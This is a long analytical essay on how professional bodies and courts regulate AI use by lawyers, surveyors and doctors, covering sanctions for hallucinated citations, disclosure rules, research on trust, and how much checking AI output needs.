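Public sanctions over AI errors are concentrated in litigation, probably because errors are easy to catch there. An opponent has the skill and motive to check every citation, and a judge can impose a sanction at once. A surveyor's report usually goes to a client who can neither check it that closely nor sanction the surveyor, and RICS has been able to enforce its AI standard only since March 2026. A lack of published cases in a profession is therefore weak evidence that its members use AI carefully.

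Outside the legal profession, the consequences may be commercial. In 2025 the consultancy Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee for a report to the Australian government after a reader found references that did not exist. A refund is not a disciplinary finding and does not establish who should have checked the references. Professional bodies that want to learn from such cases could require firms to report them.

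Employers can act on conduct that a client or opponent would never see. Brinsa describes two investigations by the office that examines misconduct by US Justice Department lawyers. The office found that one prosecutor had blamed fabricated quotations on a draft filed by mistake and concealed that they came from AI. Another lawyer had uploaded confidential documents, some containing employees' medical information, to a public AI platform. The department detected the first upload itself. Both cases went to another unit for possible discipline.

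### Writing separate duties for individuals and firms

These decisions suggest that a guideline should give individuals and firms different duties and specify what evidence each must be able to produce. Will's order of 1 July is a useful model. She asked Rollo who entered the prompts, how the output got into the brief, what instructions the paralegal received and whether any lawyer checked the cited text. She asked the firm to provide the policies in force at the time, and to explain how it had communicated them to the people involved and what safeguards and training it had or planned. A firm that can answer such questions from its ordinary records will not have to reconstruct events from memory six months later.

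Guidelines need to spell out the duty to correct an error. Rollo responded to errors by changing the punctuation, and the law centre in *Ayinde* offered to fix the citations later. A guideline can require the professional to return to the original source, check every statement that depends on it, and tell the people who relied on the work what was wrong.

A short set of clauses could cover the main points:

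- The member who approves a piece of work must make the required checks, or confirm that a competent person has made them, and answers for the decision to rely on the output.
- A supervisor must review work in proportion to the junior's experience, and must investigate any warning that an output is false.
- The firm must provide the time, training and access to sources that the checks require, must test whether staff carry them out, and must act on reports of faulty tools.
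- A panel must consider whether the member had the time, information and authority to find the error.

The first clause is looser than the Delaware court's rule, which leaves a lawyer responsible for verification even after a colleague's review. A stricter version would suit court filings, where the number of sources is limited. In a hospital, where one consultant may supervise hundreds of decisions a week, nobody could comply with it. The last clause answers the moral crumple zone objection without giving members a general excuse, because a member who had an hour and a free database to check the work could not rely on that clause.

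### Whether sanctions deter

Judges often justify fines as a way to deter others, though the amounts are usually modest. The comparable cases listed in the federal decision *Gardner v. Combs* (2025) include fines of $1,000, $1,500 and $6,000. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana discussed a New York case in which the lawyer had expressed regret, had never used AI for drafting before and had taken further training. The New York judge still thought a $1,000 fine was necessary to deter future misconduct.

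Nobody has established how well penalties deter lawyers from filing unchecked citations. Publicity about fines may have persuaded many lawyers to check their citations, but those lawyers can't be identified from court records. The known cases involve only lawyers who weren't deterred, and their number also depends on how many lawyers use AI and how hard opponents look for errors.

Individual cases at least show that a sanction does not always change the behaviour of the person who receives it. In April 2026 a US federal court dealt with a lawyer's second violation of Rule 11, the rule against improper filings. He asked for a "modest" penalty of $950 because he had already paid more than $73,000 in other sanctions, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog. The court refused, noting that the earlier sanctions were for separate conduct. In a second incident involving the barrister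 in *Ayinde*, another court learned a week after the costs hearing that documents she had written for a different case cited decisions that did not exist, although she may have written those documents before the hearing.

A more basic reason to doubt that larger fines would solve the problem is that a penalty can deter only a person who sees a risk, and someone who believes an AI's invented case is real sees none. The High Court similarly observed that the decision falsely attributed to the judge was always going to fail as a deliberate deception. The threat of a penalty has to influence busy professionals earlier, when they decide whether to check at all. Criminologists have generally found that the likelihood of being caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment. If the same holds for professionals, a firm that opens a few sources in a random selection of reports each month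 may achieve more than a regulator that doubles its maximum fine.

Severe penalties can also encourage concealment. Courts have partly guarded against this by treating candour as a reason for leniency. In August 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware declined to sanction a lawyer who had quickly disclosed AI errors and taken full responsibility, but warned that further mistakes in the case might lead to sanctions. In another case in the same court, a magistrate judge found three lawyers in breach but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two, as reported in Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. The third had received the filing at the last minute but still accepted responsibility.

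Lawyers who repeat or prolong the problem have fared much worse. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a federal judge removed a California lawyer from a Massachusetts case and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 in costs after finding fictitious material in three filings. In New York, a judge imposed sanctions that ended the case, then ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the opposing lawyers who had uncovered the false citations. He had given them the "runaround" when they tried to collect, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. A sanction that ends a case can also punish the client, who may not have known that the lawyer was using AI.

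A professional body can follow the courts by promising to treat quickly disclosing an error as mitigation. Some members may then take slightly less care at the start because they expect leniency. The policy is probably still worthwhile, because a client can act on a correction that arrives within a day but may have no remedy left by the time a disciplinary panel discovers the error.

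## Telling clients, patients and courts that AI was used

A professional who finds an AI error after delivering the work has to tell the people who relied on it. Guidelines differ much more on whether to mention AI when nothing has gone wrong. People want this information for different reasons, though many guidelines justify disclosure simply as "transparency". A patient deciding whether a company may process a recording of their consultation needs different facts from a judge deciding how far to believe an expert.

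### Four purposes of disclosure

One purpose of disclosure is to ask for consent, usually because the AI will handle something private. The professional must ask beforehand and must not treat silence as consent. According to Pullinger and Rowlands, the RICS standard for surveyors bars firms from uploading private and confidential data to an AI system without express written consent in advance from the people affected.

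A chance to object is a weaker right than a right to give or refuse consent. The professional tells the client about the planned use of AI and goes ahead unless the client objects, so silence counts as agreement. Clients need this notice while the professional can still do the work another way, and they need to know the disadvantages of refusing.

Disclosure can also help others check the work. In a February 2026 consultation on court documents, the Civil Justice Council asked whether parties should be free to use public machine translation for a foreign witness's statement, provided they name the tool so that opponents can run the original through it themselves.

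The last purpose is trust. Clients who discover the AI on their own may wonder what else the professional left out.

| Purpose | Whom to tell | When | What to tell them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | The person whose information or treatment is at stake | Before the use, then wait for a yes | What the AI will do with the information, the risks and the alternatives |
| Chance to object | The client | Before the work starts, and again if the use changes | Which tasks involve AI, how to refuse, and the cost or delay of refusing |
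| Checking | Whoever has the skill to test the work, such as a judge, an opponent or another doctor | With the finished work | Which parts came from AI, and how the professional tested them |
| Trust | The client | At the start, and whenever the client asks | A short, honest description, and the name of the person responsible |

If a clause only requires members to "be transparent about AI", they have to guess which kind of disclosure a client needs. Most will choose the easiest, a sentence in the terms and conditions.

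### Rules for surveyors, lawyers and doctors

When an AI system has a material impact on the service, RICS requires members to tell every client in writing, before using it, when and for what purpose they will use it. The contract documents must also state which parts of the process involve AI, how to contest its use, how to seek redress, the extent of the firm's insurance cover for AI, if available, and how the client can opt out, "if at all". A firm can apparently refuse to offer an opt-out, but the client will know this before signing and can go elsewhere.

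RICS's summary for clients lists further information they are entitled to receive on request, including the type of system, its limitations, an overview of the firm's checks before using it and the firm's decisions about whether its output was reliable. Giving these details only on request is sensible, because few clients would read them all. But the reliability decisions are the most useful to anyone checking the work, and clients have to know these decisions exist to ask for them.

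Under the standard, a firm that decides an AI output is not fit for its intended purpose must tell the client in writing and give its reasons, but clients have to ask about output that the surveyor relied on. This is an odd gap, because output that the surveyor rejected is unlikely to harm them.

The American Bar Association's Opinion 512 makes disclosure depend on the circumstances. Lawyers must tell clients about their use of generative AI in several situations:

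- The client asks, or the terms of the engagement require it.
- The lawyer wants to put the client's confidential information into a tool that learns from what users enter. This requires informed consent.
- The output will influence a significant decision in the case, such as an assessment of the likely outcome.
- The use of AI affects the basis or reasonableness of the fee.

In other situations, lawyers have to weigh the facts, including how important the task is, how sensitive the information is and whether knowing about the AI would affect the client's confidence in the work. A general clause in an engagement letter is not informed consent. The lawyer must give the client their "best judgment" about why they are using the tool. The Illinois ARDC, which regulates lawyers in that state, quotes this requirement in its guide.

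The Illinois guide also warns that lawyers may lose the ability to switch off some AI features in their software, and so be unable to offer clients an opt-out. It encourages them to focus on safeguards instead. A guideline that gave clients a right to refuse all AI would therefore promise something firms may not be able to deliver. A right to refuse AI for a specific task, such as drafting an opinion, is easier to honour.

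RICS's approach is easier to enforce, because a panel can check whether the notice exists. Under the ABA's approach, clients don't receive notices about trivial uses, but the lawyer has to recognise when a use matters to the client.

Since January 2025, a California law known as AB 3030 has required hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices to tell patients when generative AI wrote a message about their health, and to explain how to reach a human. The notice must appear at the top of a letter or email and stay on the screen throughout an online chat. The law exempts administrative messages, such as appointment reminders, and any message that a licensed or certified health professional has read and reviewed.

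The exemption lets clinics review messages instead of disclosing that AI was used, which gives them a reason to have somebody read them. But it works only if the reviewer actually reads the messages. Patients whose doctor approves 40 drafts in five minutes aren't told about the AI, although they have more reason to be wary than patients whose doctor reads each draft closely.

### The Civil Justice Council's proposals

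In England and Wales, the Civil Justice Council approached the disclosure of AI use differently for different types of document. It published proposals on 17 February 2026 and a final report with 15 recommendations at the end of October, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use*.

| Document | February proposal | Final recommendation |
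|---|---|---|
| Statements of case, skeleton arguments | No declaration, provided a named lawyer takes responsibility | No declaration |
| Trial witness statements | A declaration that AI did not generate the content, or alter, strengthen, dilute or rephrase the evidence | A declaration by the witness that AI did not generate or influence the substantive content |
| Experts' reports | An explanation of any AI use beyond administrative tasks, naming the tools | A declaration where AI generated or influenced the substantive content, detailed enough for others to test the evidence |

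The Council exempted lawyers' own drafting partly because lawyers are already responsible for what they file. It also reasoned that AI is becoming so common in legal software that it may soon be hard to tell when a lawyer has used it, and that a declaration could lead to more questions for the court and more delay. The February report added that naming the tool might suggest that responsibility had moved from the lawyer to the software. The final report rejected a general duty to name tools.

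Witness statements are different because the evidence has to be in the witness's own words. Partway through its work, the working group was still considering whether cross-examination and the signed statement of truth were sufficient without a new declaration (Legal Futures, *Civil and criminal courts put focus on witnesses' use of AI*). It eventually recommended a declaration for witnesses of fact, but not for lawyers who sign a statement in their professional role (Carolino, 2026, *Report addresses AI use to prepare documents in UK civil proceedings*).

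The October wording can cover uses of AI that the February wording would miss. Suppose a witness asks a chatbot to summarise two years of emails and then describes the events to a solicitor, who writes down every word. The chatbot has not written or altered any of the statement, so the February declaration would probably have been true. But the summary may have affected which events the witness remembered, so the witness may be unable to say truthfully that AI had no influence. The final wording addresses this danger more directly but is harder to apply. Law360's *Lawyers Left Guessing On AI Influence In Witness Statements* reports complaints from lawyers that even routine preparation and research could fall within it.

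Experts may use AI to produce part of their evidence, as long as they explain its use. In a 2025 survey of 525 expert witnesses cited in the February report, 20% had used AI in that role. An expert who doesn't disclose this may appear to have made a judgement that came from the software. In *Cornwall Council v M*, a family case, an independent social worker used Microsoft Copilot to produce a parenting assessment and assessments of relatives who might care for the children. The judge found that AI had influenced a significant part of the evidence and could not give it much weight (So, 2026, *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use*).

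Mrs Justice Joanna Smith, who co-chaired the working group, expects an expert's declaration to explain the method and why AI was appropriate for the task, but to name the tool only in exceptional cases. The recommendations are not binding until the court rules change. But according to So, Smith urged experts at a conference in November to start disclosing immediately, and warned that those who did not could face searching questions in cross-examination. She also advised them to discuss any planned use of AI with the solicitors who instruct them, even if their instructions do not mention it.

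### Courts that require certificates

Some American courts require disclosure from lawyers too, but only when they have used AI. In the Northern District of Texas, a lawyer who prepares a brief with generative AI must disclose this on the first page, and the judge can order the lawyer to identify which parts were prepared with it. Magistrate Judge José Arteaga of the Eastern District of Pennsylvania requires more in an order of May 2025, which the Civil Justice Council quotes. Anyone who prepares a filing with generative AI must identify the AI-generated passages, name the tool, explain how they used it and certify that they have verified every citation.

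If lawyers must file a certificate only when they have used AI, a judge who sees no certificate cannot tell whether the lawyer used no AI, forgot the rule, did not realise that a research database contained AI or deliberately hid it. A certificate on every filing removes this ambiguity. The Supreme Court of New South Wales, in Australia, applies this approach to evidence by requiring every affidavit and witness statement to include a disclosure that AI did not generate its content.

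In November 2023 the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit proposed that all filers certify either that they had not used generative AI to draft a document or that a human had checked the generated text for accuracy. It dropped the proposal in June 2024 after lawyers objected that existing rules already covered the problem.

Requiring a certificate with every brief makes it easier to punish lawyers who lie, but it also makes signing routine. The certificate will become less informative as AI spreads, because the statement "AI was used" doesn't help a judge decide which briefs to check if nearly all of them involve AI at some stage. A lawyer's confirmation of having opened every cited case remains useful, but it would be just as useful on a brief written without AI.

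Courts can instead ask about AI use only when they have a reason to. Singapore's guidance requires no declaration in advance but allows the court to request one. The October 2025 guidance to judges in England and Wales says lawyers have no reason to mention AI they have used responsibly, though this may depend on context. It also suggests that judges may sometimes need to ask lawyers to confirm that they have verified their research. This approach creates much less paperwork, but it depends on a judge becoming suspicious.

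### What disclosure does to trust

The best-known experiments found that disclosing AI use reduces trust, though professional bodies often assume that it builds trust. *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) describes 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, including students, legal analysts, hiring managers and investors. In every experiment, participants had less trust in people or firms that disclosed using AI than in those that made no such disclosure.

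*Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025), a release from the researchers' university, reports how much trust fell in three cases. Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less when their advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. These losses are moderate, and a 20% fall in trust does not mean that one client in five would leave. Trust also fell among participants who knew AI well and used it often.

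In the study, trust fell even when the disclosure was worded more gently, for example by saying that the AI had only proofread the text or that a human had reviewed its output. This is awkward for professional bodies, since most of them recommend reassuring people that a qualified person has checked the work.

*How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, a follow-up by the same researchers, examined why disclosure reduces trust. People who learned that someone had used AI saw the way the work was done as less typical. They then saw the person as less committed and less authentic, and so trusted them less. Their objection is therefore partly about effort and sincerity, and evidence that the output is accurate may not address it.

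Other experiments had similar results. *LLM or Human?* (2026) summarises research in which people rated identical texts far more highly when they were labelled "Human" than when they were labelled "AI". In another experiment, the AI label did not change how much people trusted the quality of a text, but they considered its author less qualified.

The amount of detail in a disclosure may affect trust. Prajod (2026), in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, showed 40 people news articles with no AI notice, a one-line notice or a detailed one. Trust, measured by a questionnaire and by decisions about whether to subscribe, fell only with the detailed notice. With 40 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a small fall after the one-line notice, so it does not contradict Schilke and Reimann. It suggests that professionals who explain their AI use fully may lose more trust than those who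 mention it briefly.

None of these experiments followed real clients through a long professional relationship, in which a surveyor or doctor has other ways to earn trust. The response to a client's doubts also seems to matter. *Are you an AI?* (2026) found that crisis counsellors who acknowledged clients' suspicions that they were talking to an AI and reassured them had markedly better outcomes than those who avoided the subject. These counsellors may be better at the job in general, so the reassurance may not explain all of the difference. But a rule that members must answer honestly when a client asks would impose little burden.

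### The penalty for honesty

If, as these findings suggest, clients have less trust in professionals who disclose using AI, members have a reason to keep quiet, and the clients of those who do won't know that AI was used. Under a disclosure rule, careful members could then lose business while careless members avoid the loss by not complying.

Schilke and Reimann themselves reply that concealment can reduce trust more than disclosure does, since trust fell furthest when somebody else revealed the AI use. But that risk deters only people who expect to be exposed. Suppose disclosure would lower trust in a surveyor by 20 points on a 100-point scale and exposure would lower it by 50. A surveyor who cared only about trust would do better to stay silent unless the chance of exposure was above 40%. For an AI-drafted paragraph in a survey report, the real chance is probably far lower.

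A regulator can raise that chance. Schilke and Reimann suggest that a mandatory policy could work if organisations enforce it strictly with tools such as AI detectors. But detectors are a poor basis for discipline, because they sometimes flag text that a person wrote. A professional body can do better by requiring firms to keep a register of their AI systems, as RICS does. An inspector can then pick ten client files and compare their notices with the register. If the duty applies to every firm, an honest firm also loses fewer clients to competitors who say nothing.

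The researchers also recommend making AI use seem normal and legitimate at work, which could reduce the penalty. They do not know whether the penalty will fade as AI becomes more familiar. If it does, the notices may also stop prompting people to look more closely.

The simplest reply is to require fewer disclosures. A notice that would not let anyone consent, object or check the work could only be justified as a way to build trust, and the experiments suggest that it would not help much with that. The Civil Justice Council's treatment of skeleton arguments follows this logic.

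Some loss of trust may be justified, though. A client who believes that a surveyor wrote an opinion and then learns that software drafted most of it may be right to trust it less. The experiments measured how much people trusted, and a fall could bring their trust closer to what the work deserves or further from it. Under Opinion 512, if knowing about the AI would affect a client's confidence, that is a reason to tell them. On that view, Schilke and Reimann's results strengthen the case for disclosure.

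### Whether disclosure reduces over-reliance

Disclosure could reduce over-reliance by prompting the recipient to check the work. Prajod found some evidence of this among news readers, who checked an article's sources more often after either kind of disclosure, and most often after the detailed one. The experiment did not test whether they caught more errors. News readers can follow a source in a few seconds, whereas a patient cannot check how a scan was interpreted and a house buyer cannot inspect the roof.

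A notice that AI "may make mistakes" worries most clients without giving them a way to act on it. It can also serve as a disclaimer, because the firm can later argue that the client knew the risk. A guideline that relies on these clients to find AI errors defeats its own purpose. Disclosing AI use so that others can check the work makes more sense in court, where the opposing side has lawyers, often its own expert, and good reason to look for mistakes.

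Clients can still check facts about themselves. A patient who receives an AI-drafted letter may not be able to assess the diagnosis but can see that the letter lists a drug they stopped taking last year. Professionals can therefore include a specific question in the notice, such as whether the list of medicines is correct.

Disclosure might also make professionals more likely to check AI output, if they have to describe their checks to the client. But it could instead lead them to check less, if they feel that they have done their duty by warning the client. Disclosure made advice worse in a 2005 experiment on conflicts of interest by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore. People estimated the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers, some of whom earned more if the estimate was high. When those advisers had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised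 did not discount the advice enough to make up for it. No experiment seems to have tested whether professionals who must disclose AI use accept fewer of its errors, so a professional body should not count disclosure as a safeguard against over-reliance.

### Two sample notices

Both of these invented notices come from a surveying firm that has agreed to inspect a house. The first is close to what many firms put in their terms:

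> We may use artificial intelligence (AI) to improve the quality and efficiency of our services. AI can make mistakes. By instructing us, you agree to our use of AI.

The second covers the same inspection:

> We would like to use an image-recognition program to check about 400 drone photographs of your roof for possible damage. It can miss damage under moss or in shadow. Amira Khan, a chartered surveyor, will look at every photograph it picks out and a random tenth of the rest. She will also inspect the loft, and she is responsible for the report. The photographs will show your garden, so we will upload them only if you sign below. If you would rather not, Ms Khan will go through all of them herself, which adds £120 and two days. Please tell us about any leaks or past repairs, because the program has no information about them. Our indemnity insurance covers this use. If you think the program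 has led to a mistake, you can write to James Obi, who will ask another surveyor to review the photographs free of charge.

The first notice gives the client nothing to act on. "May use" could mean that AI books the appointment or writes the whole report. The notice warns of mistakes without saying who will look for them, and hiring the firm counts as consent, so a client who objects can only leave.

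In the second notice, the firm asks for consent to the upload, offers an alternative with a stated price and names the person responsible. The client has to supply only what a homeowner would know. The firm also makes commitments that can be checked later, since a tribunal could establish whether Khan looked at a tenth of the remaining photographs. However, the notice is long and, judging by the experiments, may reduce trust despite the promise of human review. The firm must also keep it up to date. If the program starts writing the descriptions of the damage as well, the firm will have to send a new notice, whereas the first one would still be true.

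## Setting how much checking AI output needs

Most guidelines tell members to "verify" AI output without saying how much of it to check, or against what. In the longer sample notice, the surveying firm was more specific, promising that Khan would look at every photograph the program picked out and a random tenth of the rest. But a tenth may be too few. If seven of the 360 photographs the program doesn't pick out show damage, a random 36 has only a slightly better than even chance of including any of the seven.

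A guideline can require members to check all AI output, check it to an "appropriate degree" or check a sample. The right choice depends largely on how often the tool is wrong and how much work a proper check takes.

### Checking everything

Courts expect lawyers to check everything they cite. In *United States v. Farris* (2026), the Sixth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, considered a brief by Steven Howe, the court-appointed lawyer for a man appealing his sentence. CoCounsel, an AI product sold with the Westlaw legal database, had produced the first draft from documents uploaded by a member of Howe's staff. Howe then worked on it for six hours.

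The brief cited real cases but included three fake quotations. It also said that the court had reversed a sentence increase in an earlier case, when the court had upheld it. The judges held that lawyers must "carefully examine the accuracy of every citation", even when a trusted legal supplier makes the tool. They removed Howe from the appeal, refused to pay him for it and referred him for possible discipline. His six hours of work suggest that time spent on a draft is a poor measure of how well it was checked, since a lawyer can spend hours improving the argument without reading any of the cited cases.

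This standard works for a brief with 20 citations but is harder to apply to a two-page summary of a 60-page lease. If "everything" means every statement in the summary, the lawyer will miss whatever the AI left out. If it means every clause in the lease, the lawyer has to do the whole job without the AI's help.

### The ABA's "appropriate degree"

The American Bar Association's Opinion 512 requires an "appropriate degree" of independent verification, and that degree depends on the tool and the task. Muchman (2024), a member of the ABA's ethics committee, explains that reviewing documents with AI calls for more checking than using it to generate ideas. This makes sense because a lawyer who asks for ten possible arguments will research the ones worth using and loses little if the others are useless.

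The opinion is more controversial on tools built for law. It says that using such a tool, or using AI for a discrete task such as generating ideas, "may require less independent verification or review", particularly if the lawyer's experience with the tool is a reasonable basis for relying on it. In its example, a lawyer with many long contracts to summarise may not need to read them all if they test the tool on a smaller set and find the summaries accurate. Mississippi's bar copied the wording on tools into its own Opinion 267 and advised lawyers to "trust but verify".

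National Law Review's *The American Bar Association and Mississippi Bar Are Giving Lawyers Flawed AI* (May 2026) calls this allowance wrong because suppliers change their models constantly, so last month's experience may not apply today. In its opinion, the ABA itself calls the technology "a rapidly moving target" and cites research in which legal tools hallucinated in 17% to 33% of their answers. On the contracts, the article objects that the ABA does not consider how serious a missed clause would be, whether the tested contracts resemble the rest, or whether the tool might change between the test and the review.

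The objection to relying on experience seems right, partly because a lawyer who has used a tool for a year without finding a false quotation may never have looked for one. Relying on a supplier's assurances is no safer. LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* describes a lawyer who told a court that they had relied on the Lexis+ AI research tool because its maker promised accurate citations. The lawyer later received a $3,500 fine.

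National Law Review proposes that lawyers verify output according to risk, but always check citations, quotations and descriptions of cases independently. Lawyers still decide how much to check, but they base that decision on the consequences of an error, which they understand, rather than on the reliability of a program, which they usually can't assess.

### How often legal AI tools are wrong

The ABA's allowance makes sense only if tools built for law are more reliable than general chatbots. Most of these legal tools use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the program searches a collection of legal sources and a language model writes an answer from the results. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025), which the ABA cited, found that this method reduced hallucinations compared with GPT-4, a general model, but did not eliminate them. Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the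 queries accurately, and Westlaw's research tool answered 42% accurately.

Those figures are now mainly of historical interest. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) points out that the researchers finished testing in April 2024, before the companies released their current products, and that both companies disputed the results.

A later comparison, Vals AI's *VLAIR*, tested three legal products and ChatGPT on 200 US legal research questions in July 2025. The legal products were 78% to 81% accurate and ChatGPT was 80% accurate. The legal products scored six points higher on average for citing relevant and valid sources. Lawyers who answered the same questions without generative AI did worse than all four products on both measures. The two best-known suppliers, Westlaw and LexisNexis, did not take part, so the results don't cover their products. Better sources make an answer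 quicker to check, but the results don't support the idea that a tool needs less checking because it was built for law.

Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, tested Westlaw and Lexis products on 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance law in the 50 US states. They compared these products with STARA, a research tool that some of the researchers had helped build.

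| Tool | Correct answers | Correct when it said a state had the law | Share of existing laws it found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 50% | 91% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 69% | 29% |
| STARA | 83% | 76% | 87% |

The two commercial tools need different checks. A lawyer using the Westlaw survey should look up every law it lists, because half of the entries are wrong. A lawyer who did the same with the Lexis survey would catch its false entries but miss the 71% of laws it left out.

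The comparison has some weaknesses. Westlaw limited queries to 300 characters, so the researchers had to cut the background they gave it. The answer key, which government lawyers had compiled, was also incomplete. Correcting it raised STARA's accuracy to 92%, but the researchers did not make the same detailed corrections for the commercial tools.

Even a low error rate per statement can result in many faulty answers. Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, tested eight systems assembled from widely used search methods and language models. On questions about EU data protection law, the best system made about 18 claims per answer, and on average 1.5% of the claims in an answer lacked support in the sources. Yet 20.1% of its answers contained at least one unsupported claim. Half of those answers had exactly one, so a reviewer often has to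 find a single unsupported claim among many supported ones.

A professional body should not write any of these error rates into a guideline, because they depend heavily on the questions tested and often come from models that suppliers have already replaced. A firm needs to measure its own tool's error rate on its own work.

### Whether checking cancels the time saved

In *The Verification-Value Paradox*, Yuvaraj (2025) questions the common claim that AI will make legal work much cheaper. In *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (University of Auckland, 2025), Yuvaraj hypothesizes that the more AI speeds up the work, the more lawyers must spend on verifying it, so the net value will often be negligible.

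Checking an AI tool's answer can take as long as the tool saves. Lawyers in the Vals AI comparison took 25 minutes per question and the slowest AI tools took under five, according to Mondaq's *Human vs machine vs legal machine*, so the AI saves roughly 20 minutes. If its answer cites five cases, a lawyer who spends four minutes reading the relevant part of each uses up that time. Confirming only that each case exists, at 30 seconds per case, would leave more than 17 minutes but would have missed every error in *Farris*.

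Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025) replies that Yuvaraj offers no new empirical evidence, and that lawyers use AI for particular parts of a file, with gains that differ from part to part. Law Journal Newsletters (2026) likewise says that verification takes little effort for low-stakes tasks but a lot for core legal work. The debt-case experiment described earlier, in which AI made law students faster and more accurate, is also evidence against a general paradox.

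The saving can also be much larger on long tasks. Alexander (2026) reports in *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change* that CoCounsel completed each of 50 tasks in under eight minutes, while a lawyer would have needed an estimated six hours on average. Experienced lawyers preferred its work to an expert's reference answer on nearly 40% of the tasks. Alexander works for the company that makes CoCounsel, and the eight minutes do not include checking. Even so, a lawyer who spent three hours checking the result would still save nearly half the time.

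If proper checking would cancel the saving on a task, it makes sense to do the task without AI or find a more efficient way to check the output. Yuvaraj's argument doesn't justify sending out unchecked work, but it does give professional bodies a reason to set realistic checking requirements, because members under pressure will probably skip a check that makes the tool pointless.

### Quick checks and slow checks

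Some errors take seconds to find and others take as long as the original task. For legal research, the checks differ roughly as follows:

| Question | How to check | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| Does the case exist? | Look it up in a legal database | Under a minute |
| Is the quotation genuine? | Search the text of the decision | About a minute |
| Does the case support the statement? | Read the passage and enough around it to understand it | Several minutes or more |
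| Does it apply here? | Check the jurisdiction, the date and later decisions | Several minutes or more |
| What is missing? | Search the sources independently of the AI's answer | Possibly as long as the original research |

*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a legal claim with a real citation is reliable only if the source supports that particular claim, in the right jurisdiction and at the right date. Professionals may be tempted to stop after the quick checks, because a real case with a correct reference looks reliable. Alexander considers the misuse of a real case potentially more dangerous than an invented case, which is relatively easy to recognise once somebody looks it up.

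An answer can also be right for the wrong reasons. In *When Accuracy Is Not Enough*, Liang, Lu and colleagues (2026) asked a small language model 300 questions about renting a home in New South Wales. Two legal experts judged whether each conclusion was correct, and separately whether the sources existed, applied to that kind of tenancy and supported what the model said. They also judged whether the model should have answered, since some questions lacked an essential fact.

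The model reached the correct conclusion in 82.3% of cases, but only 58.7% of its responses passed all the required tests. When the researchers added automatic checks on the sources and let the system ask for more information or decline to answer, the share that passed rose to 82.3%, while accuracy barely changed, at 84.0%. The model was small and old, so these rates do not apply to current products. But the gap between the two measures suggests that professionals who check only whether the conclusion sounds right can miss other problems in the response.

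Omissions are the slowest errors to check for. *ContractEval* (2025) measured how often models reported that a contract had no relevant clause when it had one. The rate was about 1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 7% for GPT-4.1 and over 30% for one small open model. Newer models have replaced these, but a reviewer who gets the answer "no related clause" still has to read the contract to check it.

Software can direct reviewers to likely problems. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) treats hallucinations as inherent in the technology and proposes highlighting omissions and unsupported claims for a human to verify. This could make checking much less work, though the reviewer then depends on a second program to find the first one's errors. Human searches can also be incomplete. The government lawyers whose survey Afane and colleagues used had spent more than six months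 on it and still missed some laws.

A guideline can make omissions easier to find by requiring members to list the points that matter for the task and look for each one in the source. For a commercial lease, the list might include rent reviews, break clauses, repairs and service charges. A surveyor would then look for a break clause in the lease, whether or not the summary mentions one.

### The RICS written decision

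For each AI output with a material impact, a named surveyor must answer for the written decision on its reliability. Pullinger and Rowlands list what this decision must contain, and each item has a different use:

- **Assumptions** are the facts the surveyor takes for granted, such as that the AI received the whole document.
- **Concerns** are the main ways in which the output could be unreliable, including any weakness in the data behind it.
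- **Reasons** explain why each concern matters for this piece of work.
- **Remedies** are whatever could lessen each concern.
- **The conclusion** weighs the effect of the concerns and states whether the output is reasonable to use for its intended purpose.

In this invented example, a surveyor is valuing a shop for a bank. An AI program has summarized the 64-page lease in two pages.

| Item | The surveyor's entry |
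|---|---|
| Assumptions | The file contains the complete signed lease and all amendments. The landlord's solicitor confirmed one amendment, from 2023, which was missing. Added it and ran the summary again. |
| Concerns | (a) The summary says the tenant can end the lease in September 2028 but gives no conditions. (b) It says the tenant pays a share of the service charge but mentions no limit. (c) The supplier did not say whether its training data included English commercial leases. |
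| Reasons | (a) Break clauses often have conditions, which affect how likely the tenant is to leave. (b) If the charge has a cap, the landlord pays the excess, which could reduce the value. (c) The program may misread terms that are standard in England. |
| Remedies | (a) Read clause 9. Done: the tenant must give six months' notice and have paid all the rent. (b) Read schedule 4 and the amendment. Done: the amendment caps the charge at £9,000 a year. (c) Compare the entries on rent, length, repairs and rent reviews with the lease. Done: all four match. |
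| Conclusion | The summary omitted a condition and a cap that both affect the valuation. With these two corrections, it is reasonable to use for this valuation. It is not suitable for advising the tenant. |

The entry is useful because the surveyor knew what a lease normally contains and opened the document to look for it. Someone who did not know that break clauses often have conditions would have had no concern to record. The standard therefore defines professional judgement as a combination of knowledge, skills, experience and scepticism.

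Sawhney, Storey and Bagust argue in *Responsible use of AI elevates surveyors professional judgement* that this step applies an existing duty to a new kind of information, so it is not new work. That describes the judgement fairly, but surveyors have to spend extra time writing it down.

The standard requires surveyors to state whether anything *could* be done about each concern, but not whether anyone did it. A surveyor could comply by writing "Clause 9 could be read in full" without reading the clause. A professional body that adopts this form should add an item recording which parts of the source the member compared with the output and what they found.

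### Registers and questions to suppliers

The written decision covers one output, while the firm's register of AI systems and its quarterly risk register cover the systems. RICS lets firms choose the form of their records, as long as the records show that the firm has met the standard.

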